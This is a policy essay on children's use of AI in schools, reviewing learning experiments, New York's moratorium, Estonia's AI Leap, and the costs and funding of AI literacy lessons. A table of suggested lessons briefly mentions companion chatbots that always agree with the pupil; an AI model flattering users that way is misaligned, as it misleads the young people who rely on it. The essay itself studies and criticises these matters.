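Liu and colleagues probably overestimated the effect in their first experiment. They excluded people who couldn't solve three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. For the second experiment, they used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 16 points to 6. They also conclude that AI makes people give up sooner. People with AI skipped more problems in the first and third experiments, but in the second the difference (10% versus 7%) could be due to chance. Participants earned the same whether they tried or not, and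 the researchers tested them within minutes, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the effect lasts or would appear when a grade depended on the answer.

The gains that Contractor and Reyes found should also be discounted somewhat. Students allowed to use AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but by then the gain was small enough to be due to chance (3.9 points, with an interval of roughly −0.3 to 8.1). Students who had been allowed to use AI also wrote somewhat better essays without it that day. The setting matters too, because students could finish before the 35 minutes were up but couldn't leave the session early, and both groups spent about the same time learning on average. A student at home can have AI write the essay in two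 minutes and then do something else.

The experiments' results are more consistent on how people used the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of participants who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Contractor and Reyes read the students' chat logs and found that those who had AI explain things kept their advantage a week later, while those who had it write for them lost theirs.

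That last comparison is the most likely to end up in a policy document, but it is very weak. Only 9% of the AI users, about six students, were in the group that had it do the work. In both studies, people also chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with. Bastani and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they assigned the version that withheld answers at random. The results from the Chilean emails on studying with a chatbot are consistent with theirs.

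For older pupils, the results support limiting what the software does rather than blocking it. A tool that gives hints and waits for the pupil to try seems harmless at worst. New York's maths and writing pilots roughly fit this description, but the city chose them based on their design and privacy rules and has not yet shown that pupils learn more with them.

None of this evidence concerns young children, since Bastani and colleagues studied high-school pupils and the others studied undergraduates and adults. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani defended the moratorium by saying that, apart from research sponsored by AI companies, he had yet to see a study showing benefits in elementary or middle school. These experiments don't show harm at that age either. He argued more convincingly from child development, saying that a six-year-old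 is too young to use a stove and a 16-year-old is not. It is a reasonable judgement, though not a research finding, that a child still learning fractions has more to lose from skipped practice than an adult who learned them decades ago, and little to lose by waiting a year for a chatbot.

### The argument about going slowly

The fullest defence of the moratoriums is *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026), which Brookings, a Washington research institute, published a few days after the announcements. Its first reason is the risk to learning and to children's relationships, mostly from "wide" use, meaning long, open-ended use of general chatbots. "Narrow" tools, which use vetted content within a well-taught lesson, look more promising, though the article cites mixed early results from Estonia's national programme as a sign that even careful designs can go wrong.

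Its second reason is that exceptions are practical, since a district can pause pupils' use while keeping translation, assistive technology and help for teachers. The third is trust. New York's draft guidance drew about 6,500 public comments, and 83% of parents in one survey thought that children need to learn to think critically without relying on AI. Brookings argues that a school can't introduce a technology successfully while fighting the families who are meant to support it. This is a good reason to consult parents, but it would apply even if they were wrong about the risks.

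Critics argue that a pause leaves pupils unprepared for a world full of AI. Brookings replies that pupils have to learn to think before they use tools that think for them. Stinton's point also counters the critics, since a 10-year-old doesn't fall behind by waiting to use software that companies design to need no training.

Ross (2026) raises a more difficult objection in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*. He points out that pupils can open the same chatbots at home and says that teaching them when to use AI may matter more than restricting it. The phone studies suggest he is right about home use. That means a block can't replace teaching, but it doesn't mean a school should allow AI in lessons. Other critics think the restrictions are too weak. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher interviewed by Mills Rodrigo, wants them to cover high-school pupils because teenagers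 rely on chatbots as free therapy. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, told the Associated Press that the city should start "at the source" by demanding safeguards in the products it buys, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026). Bastani and colleagues' results support him, since whether the chatbot did harm depended on its design.

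### A procedure for deciding

A school or government could work through these steps for each product and age group, since a single rule for "AI" will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

1. Name the harm, and check that it comes from pupils' own use. A block does nothing against a cloned voice on the telephone.
2. Find out where the use happens. If most of it is at home, a school rule needs help from parents, companies or the law, or the school should move the task into the classroom.
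3. Ask what pupils would lose by waiting. A 9-year-old loses little, a 17-year-old on a computing course may lose a lot, and a pupil who needs AI to read or communicate should be exempt from the start.
4. Look for a safer version before blocking the whole product, such as a tutor that withholds answers.
5. Decide who will enforce the rule and what it costs them to ignore it.
6. Set an end date, and measure use at school and at home before the rule begins.

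For some common cases, the steps might lead to these decisions:

| Case | Restriction | What to teach meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots, under 18 | Block at school, and require companies to check ages | Why the chatbot always agrees, and whom to go to when upset |
| General chatbots, up to about 13 | No use by pupils in class | Finding mistakes in printed AI answers |
| Essays, 14 and over | First draft in class without AI | How to ask for comments on a finished draft |
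| Tutors that give hints, 14 and over | Allow, with regular tests without AI | Trying the problem before asking |
| Cloned-voice scams, any age | None that would help | Hanging up and calling back |

A cutoff at age 13 or 14 is convenient because it matches the minimum age for the most popular chatbots and the end of New York's moratorium, but no experiment has compared pupils above and below it.

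Teaching matters most in the years just before access begins. By 13, nearly three-quarters of American children have tried a chatbot, which means many of New York's 7th- and 8th-graders already use chatbots at home that they can't use at school. Yet the city's two compulsory lessons are only for high-school pupils. One council member quoted in the announcement welcomed AI literacy lessons for younger grades, but the policy doesn't describe any. Such lessons could comply with the moratorium, since pupils can study a chatbot's answers on paper.

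When New York decides what to do after its moratorium, it could test whether the restriction worked by lifting it first in a randomly chosen half of its middle schools and keeping it for another year in the rest. Pupils in both halves would take the same writing and maths tests without AI and answer the same anonymous questions about what AI they use at home.

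## Deciding what governments and schools should fund

Few current public programmes include a comparison of that kind. Officials mostly count what is easy to count, such as hours taught, teachers trained or accounts opened. A funder looking abroad for a proven model won't find one yet, though Estonia may have results soon.

### What governments are paying for

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI education that set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for pupils. In it, he also asked companies to help supply teaching materials and told federal departments to favour AI when they award existing grants for teacher training. The order has no budget, because only Congress can provide new money. In late 2025 the Department of Education offered about $50 million for AI projects at colleges, one of the larger sums since the order. The order doesn't require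 anyone to check whether pupils use AI more safely as a result.

The European Union has put the cost on employers. Since February 2025, its AI Act has required companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems to make sure, as far as they can, that their staff are AI literate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training, and the EU amended the Act in 2026. Both versions of the duty cover people at work, so they do little for pupils or pensioners, and neither sets a test of what staff can do.

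The Commission has also worked with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on a framework for teaching AI literacy in schools. The OECD defines AI literacy as the ability to engage with, create with, question and manage AI. It is adding AI literacy to the next round of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, planned for 2029. Pupils will work with simulated AI and online tools, so the test should measure what they can do rather than what they say they know. That would improve on most AI literacy research, but the results won't show which country's lessons worked, because countries differ in too many other ways.

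PISA's existing data have the same limitation. Pupils who use chatbots for schoolwork score about 20 points lower in science than those who don't, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of an OpenAI report. The OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, warned that this doesn't mean chatbots caused the gap. Weaker pupils may ask for more help.

China has made AI lessons compulsory in some places, including Beijing, where schools have had to teach at least eight hours a year since September 2025, starting with six-year-olds. National guidance from the same year bars primary pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own. Together these rules resemble a comprehensive programme, with teaching for everyone and abstinence for the youngest. The number of hours taught is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the lessons work. D.A.R.E. had 17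 lessons and almost no effect on drug use.

### Estonia's AI Leap

AI Leap, launched in 2025, is named after Tiger Leap, the programme that put computers into Estonian schools in the 1990s. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study from a network for public servants, puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. The pilot covered about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers, or roughly €160 per person. That is expensive for a prevention programme, but it includes software as well as training.

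Teachers received paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025 and met in groups at their schools to work out how to use them. Pupils didn't get their own app until late January 2026, partly because the law didn't yet allow AI applications in formal teaching. The app is based on ChatGPT but designed to avoid giving answers. If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. Developers check the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it has pupils explain their reasoning.

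The foundation that runs the programme set itself targets, and TI-Hüpe (2026), a presentation by its director, compares them with the results.

| By May 2026 | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who had opened an account | 62% | 80% |
| Pupils with an account who used it that month | 46% | 60% |
| Teachers who had opened a ChatGPT account | 75% | 80% |
| Teachers with an account who used it that month | 54% | 60% |
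| Pupils' satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.07 | 4.2 |
| Pupils' net promoter score | −27.5 | above 0 |

The percentages for monthly use exclude pupils who never opened an account. Of the 19,674 pupils invited, 5,705 (29%) used the app that month. The net promoter score is the share of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the share who are critical of it. Here 20% would warmly recommend the app, so given the score, nearly half must have been critical of it.

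Only 182 pupils answered that survey, fewer than 1% of those invited, so the score is a very rough guide. It is also unclear what a good score would be. The main complaint was that the app asks too many questions, and some pupils said ordinary ChatGPT was better. Pupils who want to finish their homework quickly would make the same complaints about any tutor that withholds answers, including the version that avoided harm in the Turkish maths experiment. But even a well-designed app can't protect pupils who go back to using ordinary ChatGPT for free.

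Teachers were much keener. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed in spring had used AI at work. Late in 2024, 47% had never done so. Teachers who estimated how much time AI saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. Between autumn and spring, the share who had changed their homework because of AI rose from 66% to 71%, and the share who had changed their marking rose from 29% to 31%. These small increases could be due entirely to less interested teachers dropping out, since 880 teachers answered the second survey, compared with 1,117 for the first.

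Brookings also cites the 73.4% of teachers who agreed that pupils could produce good work but not explain the reasoning behind it, and presents this as a sign that even a carefully designed tool can have unintended effects. The figure is worrying, but it is weak evidence about the app because most pupils weren't using it, 90% of upper-secondary pupils had already used AI for learning by early 2024, and nobody asked the same question in schools without the programme.

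The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. The trial covers more than 9,000 pupils and uses standardised tests as well as chat logs. Apolitical expected findings by the end of 2026, but the director promised in a presentation that interim results would come during the 2026–27 school year and full results the year after. Meanwhile, the foundation plans to expand the programme this school year to new 10th-graders and vocational schools, which it puts at 38,000 pupils, and to offer tools and training to as many as 15,000 teachers of younger children. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, confirmed in November that the expansion had begun.

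Estonia therefore deserves credit for paying for a trial, but also some criticism for not waiting for its results. The foundation could reply that pupils already use chatbots, so waiting has drawbacks too. That is a fair reason to train teachers, but a weaker one for adding pupils to an app that most of those invited did not use.

### The cost of changing one person's behaviour

An expensive programme that changes pupils' behaviour can be better value than a cheap one that changes nobody's. To compare programmes, a funder can divide the cost per pupil by the share of pupils whose behaviour changed.

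The STAMPP alcohol trial is one of the few with good enough records. Agus, McKay and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-effectiveness of a combined classroom curriculum and parental intervention*, put its cost at £15 per pupil. Training teachers took 44% of the money, mainly because schools had to pay for cover while the teachers were away. Classroom time took about a third. By the final survey, 15% of the taught pupils had drunk heavily in the past month, compared with 23% of the others. (These figures are slightly lower than in the main analysis because the economists used only the two-thirds of pupils with complete records.)

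£15 / 0.08 = £187.50

So it cost about £190 to keep one pupil from heavy drinking. Because the effect's interval runs from 6 to 9 percentage points, that figure could be between £170 and £250. If the lessons replace others on the timetable and the school drops the parents' evenings, which few parents attended, the cost falls to £8 per pupil taught, or about £100 for each pupil kept from heavy drinking.

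Agus and colleagues didn't publish this ratio. They also counted what each pupil cost the health service, schools and police, and found that taught pupils cost £17 less overall, even after paying for the lessons, so there was no extra cost to divide. But the interval ran from £403 less to £368 more, because a few hospital stays cost far more than a £15 lesson, and they reasonably called the programme cost-neutral. The £190 also covers only a reduction in heavy drinking, since a fall in harm wasn't proven.

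Now suppose that an AI workshop costs £20 per pupil and aims to stop pupils pasting homework questions into a chatbot before trying them. How long the change lasts matters as much as its size, so the sum needs one more term:

cost per pupil / (share of pupils who change × years the change lasts)

The result is the price of one pupil behaving differently for one year.

| Fewer pupils do it | Lasts two weeks | Lasts one year | Lasts three years |
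|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | £26,000 | £1,000 | £333 |
| 5 percentage points | £10,400 | £400 | £133 |
| 10 percentage points | £5,200 | £200 | £67 |

The left-hand column is plausible. The gains from Geissler and colleagues' deepfake lessons faded about that quickly, and no trial of AI lessons has yet shown a change in behaviour that lasts a year. The table also shows when a refresher is worth buying. If the workshop has a 5-point effect for a year and a £5 refresher extends it for a second year, the price falls from £400 to £250. If the effect has already vanished by then, the extra £5 mostly goes towards rebuilding it.

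Funders should consider carefully where the effect in this calculation comes from. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* describes a survey of 5,000 European teenagers by the think tank ThinkYoung. Of those without a teacher's guidance, 36% had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Using that 18-point gap as the effect gives a cost of £111 per year of changed behaviour, which is better than most of the results in the table. But pupils reported their own behaviour, and those who get guidance probably differ in other ways, such as having stricter teachers. A randomised trial would very likely show a smaller effect.

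Sex education shows how widely costs and returns can vary. The Community Guide found that comprehensive programmes cost from $66 to $10,024 per person a year, in 2008 dollars. The cheapest were ordinary school courses or reached many people, and the most expensive combined many services for young people. Two studies found that each dollar returned $2.70 to $3.70, through lower medical costs and the higher incomes of people who stayed in education longer. A study of the most expensive programme found that it cost more than it saved by preventing pregnancies. A review commissioned by Washington State officials found that only one of seven pregnancy prevention programmes saved money.

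The favourable returns depend partly on preventing pregnancies, but the same reviewers could not show that pregnancies fell. A programme can also be worth paying for without saving money. Two studies estimated a net cost of $9,000 to $76,000 for each extra year of life in full health, and health systems in rich countries often pay amounts in that range for medicines.

Age also made a large difference. In one analysis, preventing pregnancies and infections saved $5.80 a year in medical costs for each participant aged 13 or 14, and $338 for each aged 18 or 19. Younger teenagers seldom become pregnant, so there is less to prevent. AI lessons probably also achieve the most for the money just before a risky behaviour becomes common, which may mean age 11 for chatbot homework and later for AI agents.

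Nobody has reliably estimated, in dollars, the harm from skipping a first draft or spending an evening confiding in a chatbot. Harm from scams is easier to estimate because victims lose money. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-related scams in 2025, or about $3.40 per adult. A campaign that cut those losses by a tenth for a year would save 34 cents per adult, which might pay for a leaflet but not a class. The savings would be larger if the lesson also worked against scams that don't use AI. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion to online crime of all kinds, or roughly $90 each, so a class that has them practise hanging up and calling back could pay for itself by preventing a modest share of those losses. Many victims never report a loss, so the actual savings would be larger than these figures suggest.

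### Lessons paid for by the companies

AI companies pay for some AI education, so schools get it free. Tobacco companies once did something similar. In 1998 Philip Morris, then America's largest cigarette maker, began a television campaign for teenagers called "Think. Don't Smoke". Two years later the independent American Legacy Foundation launched a rival campaign called "truth", which attacked the industry for deceiving young people.

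Farrelly and colleagues (2002) compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before "truth" began and one ten months later. Teenagers who had seen "truth" advertisements had more negative attitudes to tobacco. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not, and they were more open to smoking. The surveys don't prove that the company's campaign encouraged anyone to smoke, since teenagers drawn to smoking may remember such advertisements better. The president of the foundation behind "truth" was also one of the researchers, so the study was not independent of the campaign.

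Stronger evidence on behaviour came in 2005, when Farrelly and colleagues compared parts of the country that had seen far more of the "truth" campaign with parts that had seen less. Smoking among pupils in 8th, 10th and 12th grade fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22% of the fall to the campaign, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The campaign cost about $324 million over its first years, or around $1,100 for each young smoker prevented. That is several times the STAMPP figure, but smoking does much more damage than an occasional night of heavy drinking. Wakefield and colleagues (2006) used similar differences in exposure to study the tobacco companies' own anti-smoking advertisements. Those aimed at teenagers generally had no effect, while those telling parents to talk to their children were associated with more smoking among older pupils.

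The campaigns differed in style as well as in sponsor. Philip Morris told teenagers not to smoke but gave them little reason, and a health charity could have made the same dull advertisement. Tobacco money also funded "truth", through a 1998 legal settlement in which cigarette companies paid American states, but the companies didn't write the advertisements. Who controls the content probably matters more than where the money comes from.

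AI companies now spend heavily on education. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $23 million to the American Federation of Teachers for an academy that aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, or about $58 per teacher. In August 2026, *Partnering with OpenAI to Prepare the First AI Generation* (2026) announced that OpenAI would work with Code.org, a non-profit that supplies computing lessons to many schools and supported the OECD and Commission's literacy framework. OpenAI also says that its programme for governments offers training, certificates and research, and that the programme's first partners include Estonia and Greece.

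There are reasonable arguments for accepting money from AI companies. In the ThinkYoung survey, 79% of teenagers had used AI for schoolwork but only 47% had received guidance on how to use it, and many schools cannot afford training. The companies know how their products fail and can change them when teachers complain. Unlike cigarette makers, they can also profit from safe use. A company loses little if pupils learn to catch a chatbot's mistakes, and may keep them as customers for longer.

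An AI company does lose business if pupils learn to do without AI. OpenAI's *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025), the company's plan for teenagers' AI literacy, argues that they should have broad access to AI at home and at school. Code.org's announcement says the only question is whether young people will use AI responsibly, not whether they will use it. Both documents discuss judgement and limits sensibly. But sponsored lessons may be biased by omission, teaching prompting and checking well without ever mentioning the tasks a pupil should do without AI. Independent researchers can leave this out too, as Clerc and colleagues did, so the omission doesn't prove a sponsor's influence. A funder can check for it in ten minutes by reading the lesson plans.

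The teachers' union shows that a recipient can keep its own opinions. In 2026, with the academy already under way, it called for limits on screens in elementary schools and a tax on big technology companies. Such a tax could pay for AI lessons on much the same terms as the tobacco settlement paid for "truth". Until then, a school authority could accept company money on conditions like these:

- *Control.* The money goes into a fund run by the authority or a university, and donors have no say over the lessons.
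- *Content.* Lessons work with rival products, and include tasks for which pupils should not use AI at all.
- *Testing.* Researchers whom the company doesn't pay directly choose the outcomes in advance and publish every result.
- *Data.* The company can't train its models on pupils' conversations, which AI Leap already insists on.
- *Price.* The contract fixes what the software will cost once the free period ends, and how the school can leave.

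According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, OpenAI itself tells governments that accounts opened, hours of use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse. Governments should follow this advice. The approach in Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) is worth copying. Accelerate, an American education non-profit, commissioned independent studies of AI tools in real classrooms and promised to publish a summary of each one, including the disappointing ones.

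The condition on price matters because a free product may become more expensive once a school depends on it. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* summarises a study that the Estonian foundation commissioned from the University of Tartu's ethics centre. Its 12 risks include a supplier raising its prices, a service failing in the middle of the school year, and a foreign company's software conveying values that conflict with Estonia's. The study also notes that an app built in Estonia, the obvious remedy, might be worse and less secure. *EIA pohisonumid* (2026), the main messages of a national report on human development, calls dependence on a few large firms a serious problem in the longer term.

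### Ranking the options

This ranking lists the options with the strongest evidence first. It gives more weight to evidence about AI than to evidence from other fields, and more weight to measures of behaviour than to opinions or quiz scores.

| Option | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safer product defaults | A tutor that withheld answers avoided the harm that a plain chatbot did | Pupils can switch to another product |
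| 2. Practice-based lessons with boosters | STAMPP, and some comprehensive sex education | Trials with AI are small and short |
| 3. Adult campaigns that teach one action | Security advice changed behaviour online, and "truth" reduced smoking | Nobody has tested one against cloned voices |
| 4. Teacher training | Most successful courses included it | No trial shows that it changes how pupils use AI |
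| 5. One-off talks | Knowledge rises | Effects on behaviour are small or fade |
| 6. Posters and warnings | Cheap, and fine for a simple instruction | Often no effect, and some may backfire |

Safer defaults come first because they work without anyone having to remember a lesson. Bastani and colleagues tested one in a large randomised experiment and measured what students had learned by testing them without AI. No trial of an ordinary AI literacy lesson has done this on that scale. The OECD argues for safer defaults by pointing out that schools give young children blunt scissors and keep chemistry labs locked until pupils have had training. It says chatbots for children should use strong filters and never pose as a friend. However, AI Leap shows the limits of offering the safe version as a separate app. Governments would probably achieve more by requiring safer settings for minors in the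 chatbots that minors already use.

Lessons with practice and boosters come next, mainly because of STAMPP. The evidence for practice itself is thin, so a school should buy a course for the particular actions it teaches, not because it is interactive. The OECD (2026) suggests that pupils build skills first without generative AI, then with educational versions, and finally with general chatbots. That order seems sensible, although no trial has tested it.

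Asking adults to agree on a family password is an easier request than asking teenagers to stay away from a drug. The poor results of the American advertisements against marijuana and methamphetamine could still justify ranking adult campaigns lower, but that difference weakens the comparison.

Teacher training is hard to rank as a funding priority because good lessons usually depend on it. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that teachers who used AI to plan lessons spent less time planning, and their lessons were no worse. That is a reason to train teachers, but it doesn't make pupils safer. Training should come with a lesson for the teacher to teach, and funders should judge the training by what pupils do.

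One-off talks and posters mostly deserve to rank low among funding options, although in one phishing experiment a short warning did as well as training. Where a talk would achieve no more than a poster, the poster is the better choice because it costs less.

Independent trials don't fit in the table because they don't protect anyone directly, but they can still be the best thing to fund. Fesler and colleagues reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect, none of which measured the effect on American pupils. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), an update published in November, raises the total to 52, including five studies of tools for pupils in American schools. The evidence is growing fast, but most studies test whether an AI tool helps people perform or learn. Trials of lessons that teach people to use AI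 safely are much rarer, and a government that paid for a few good ones would help other countries decide what to fund.

### A budget in three stages

Suppose a city has 50,000 pupils of the right age and is considering the £20 workshop. Teaching them all would cost £1 million a year. The costs of the earlier stages below are also invented, but the proportions are realistic.

| Stage | What the money pays for | Cost |
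|---|---|---|
| Pilot, one term | 10 classes, rewriting the lesson, trying out the test | £40,000 |
| Randomised trial, about 18 months | 84 classes, two rounds of tests, outside researchers | £300,000 |
| Expansion | The workshop for every pupil | £1 million a year |
| Checks during expansion | New tests and a comparison group | £50,000 a year |

The pilot is meant to check whether teachers can deliver the lesson in the time available and whether pupils understand the test. Ten classes are too few to show that the workshop works, so the city should ignore any impressive percentages from the pilot. The city should go on to a trial only if teachers taught most of the lesson as planned and none of the serious warning signs appeared.

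Before the trial, the city should write down the most it would pay to change one person's behaviour for a year. If it chooses £500 and expects the effect to last a year, a workshop that costs £20 per person has to reduce the behaviour by at least 4 percentage points, because £20 / 0.04 = £500. The city should also commit to basing its decision on the test given a full school year later.

A trial of that size would measure the effect to within about 7 points either way, which suggests a rule with three outcomes:

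- *At least 7 points better than the control group.* Expand, since the workshop is very likely to have some effect and its estimated price is below the limit.
- *No better, or worse.* Close the programme and publish the result.
- *Anything in between.* Add more classes to the trial, or change the lesson and test it again, but don't expand yet.

The middle outcome is quite likely and the hardest to accept, because a 5-point improvement could be luck but looks like success to everyone who worked on the lesson. The city can limit the frustration by setting aside money at the start for a second round.

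The first two stages cost £340,000 before most pupils have had a lesson, but they could prevent a much larger waste. A city that expands at once will probably keep the workshop for years, and five years would cost £5 million. If there is an even chance that the workshop does nothing, the trial saves £2.5 million on average. The odds could well be worse than even, since only about a fifth of the American attempts to repeat successful sex education programmes clearly worked. A single school can't afford any of this, but it could offer its classes to a trial that a city or ministry runs.

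The city should keep testing the workshop as it expands. Schools can't all start in the same term, so the city could choose the order by lottery and compare schools that have started with those still waiting. Once every school has the workshop, the city can test the old version against a new one, since the workshop will need updating anyway as chatbots change. The contract should end after three years unless the latest results justify renewing it. Without an end date, a course can continue long after evidence against it appears, as D.A.R.E. did.
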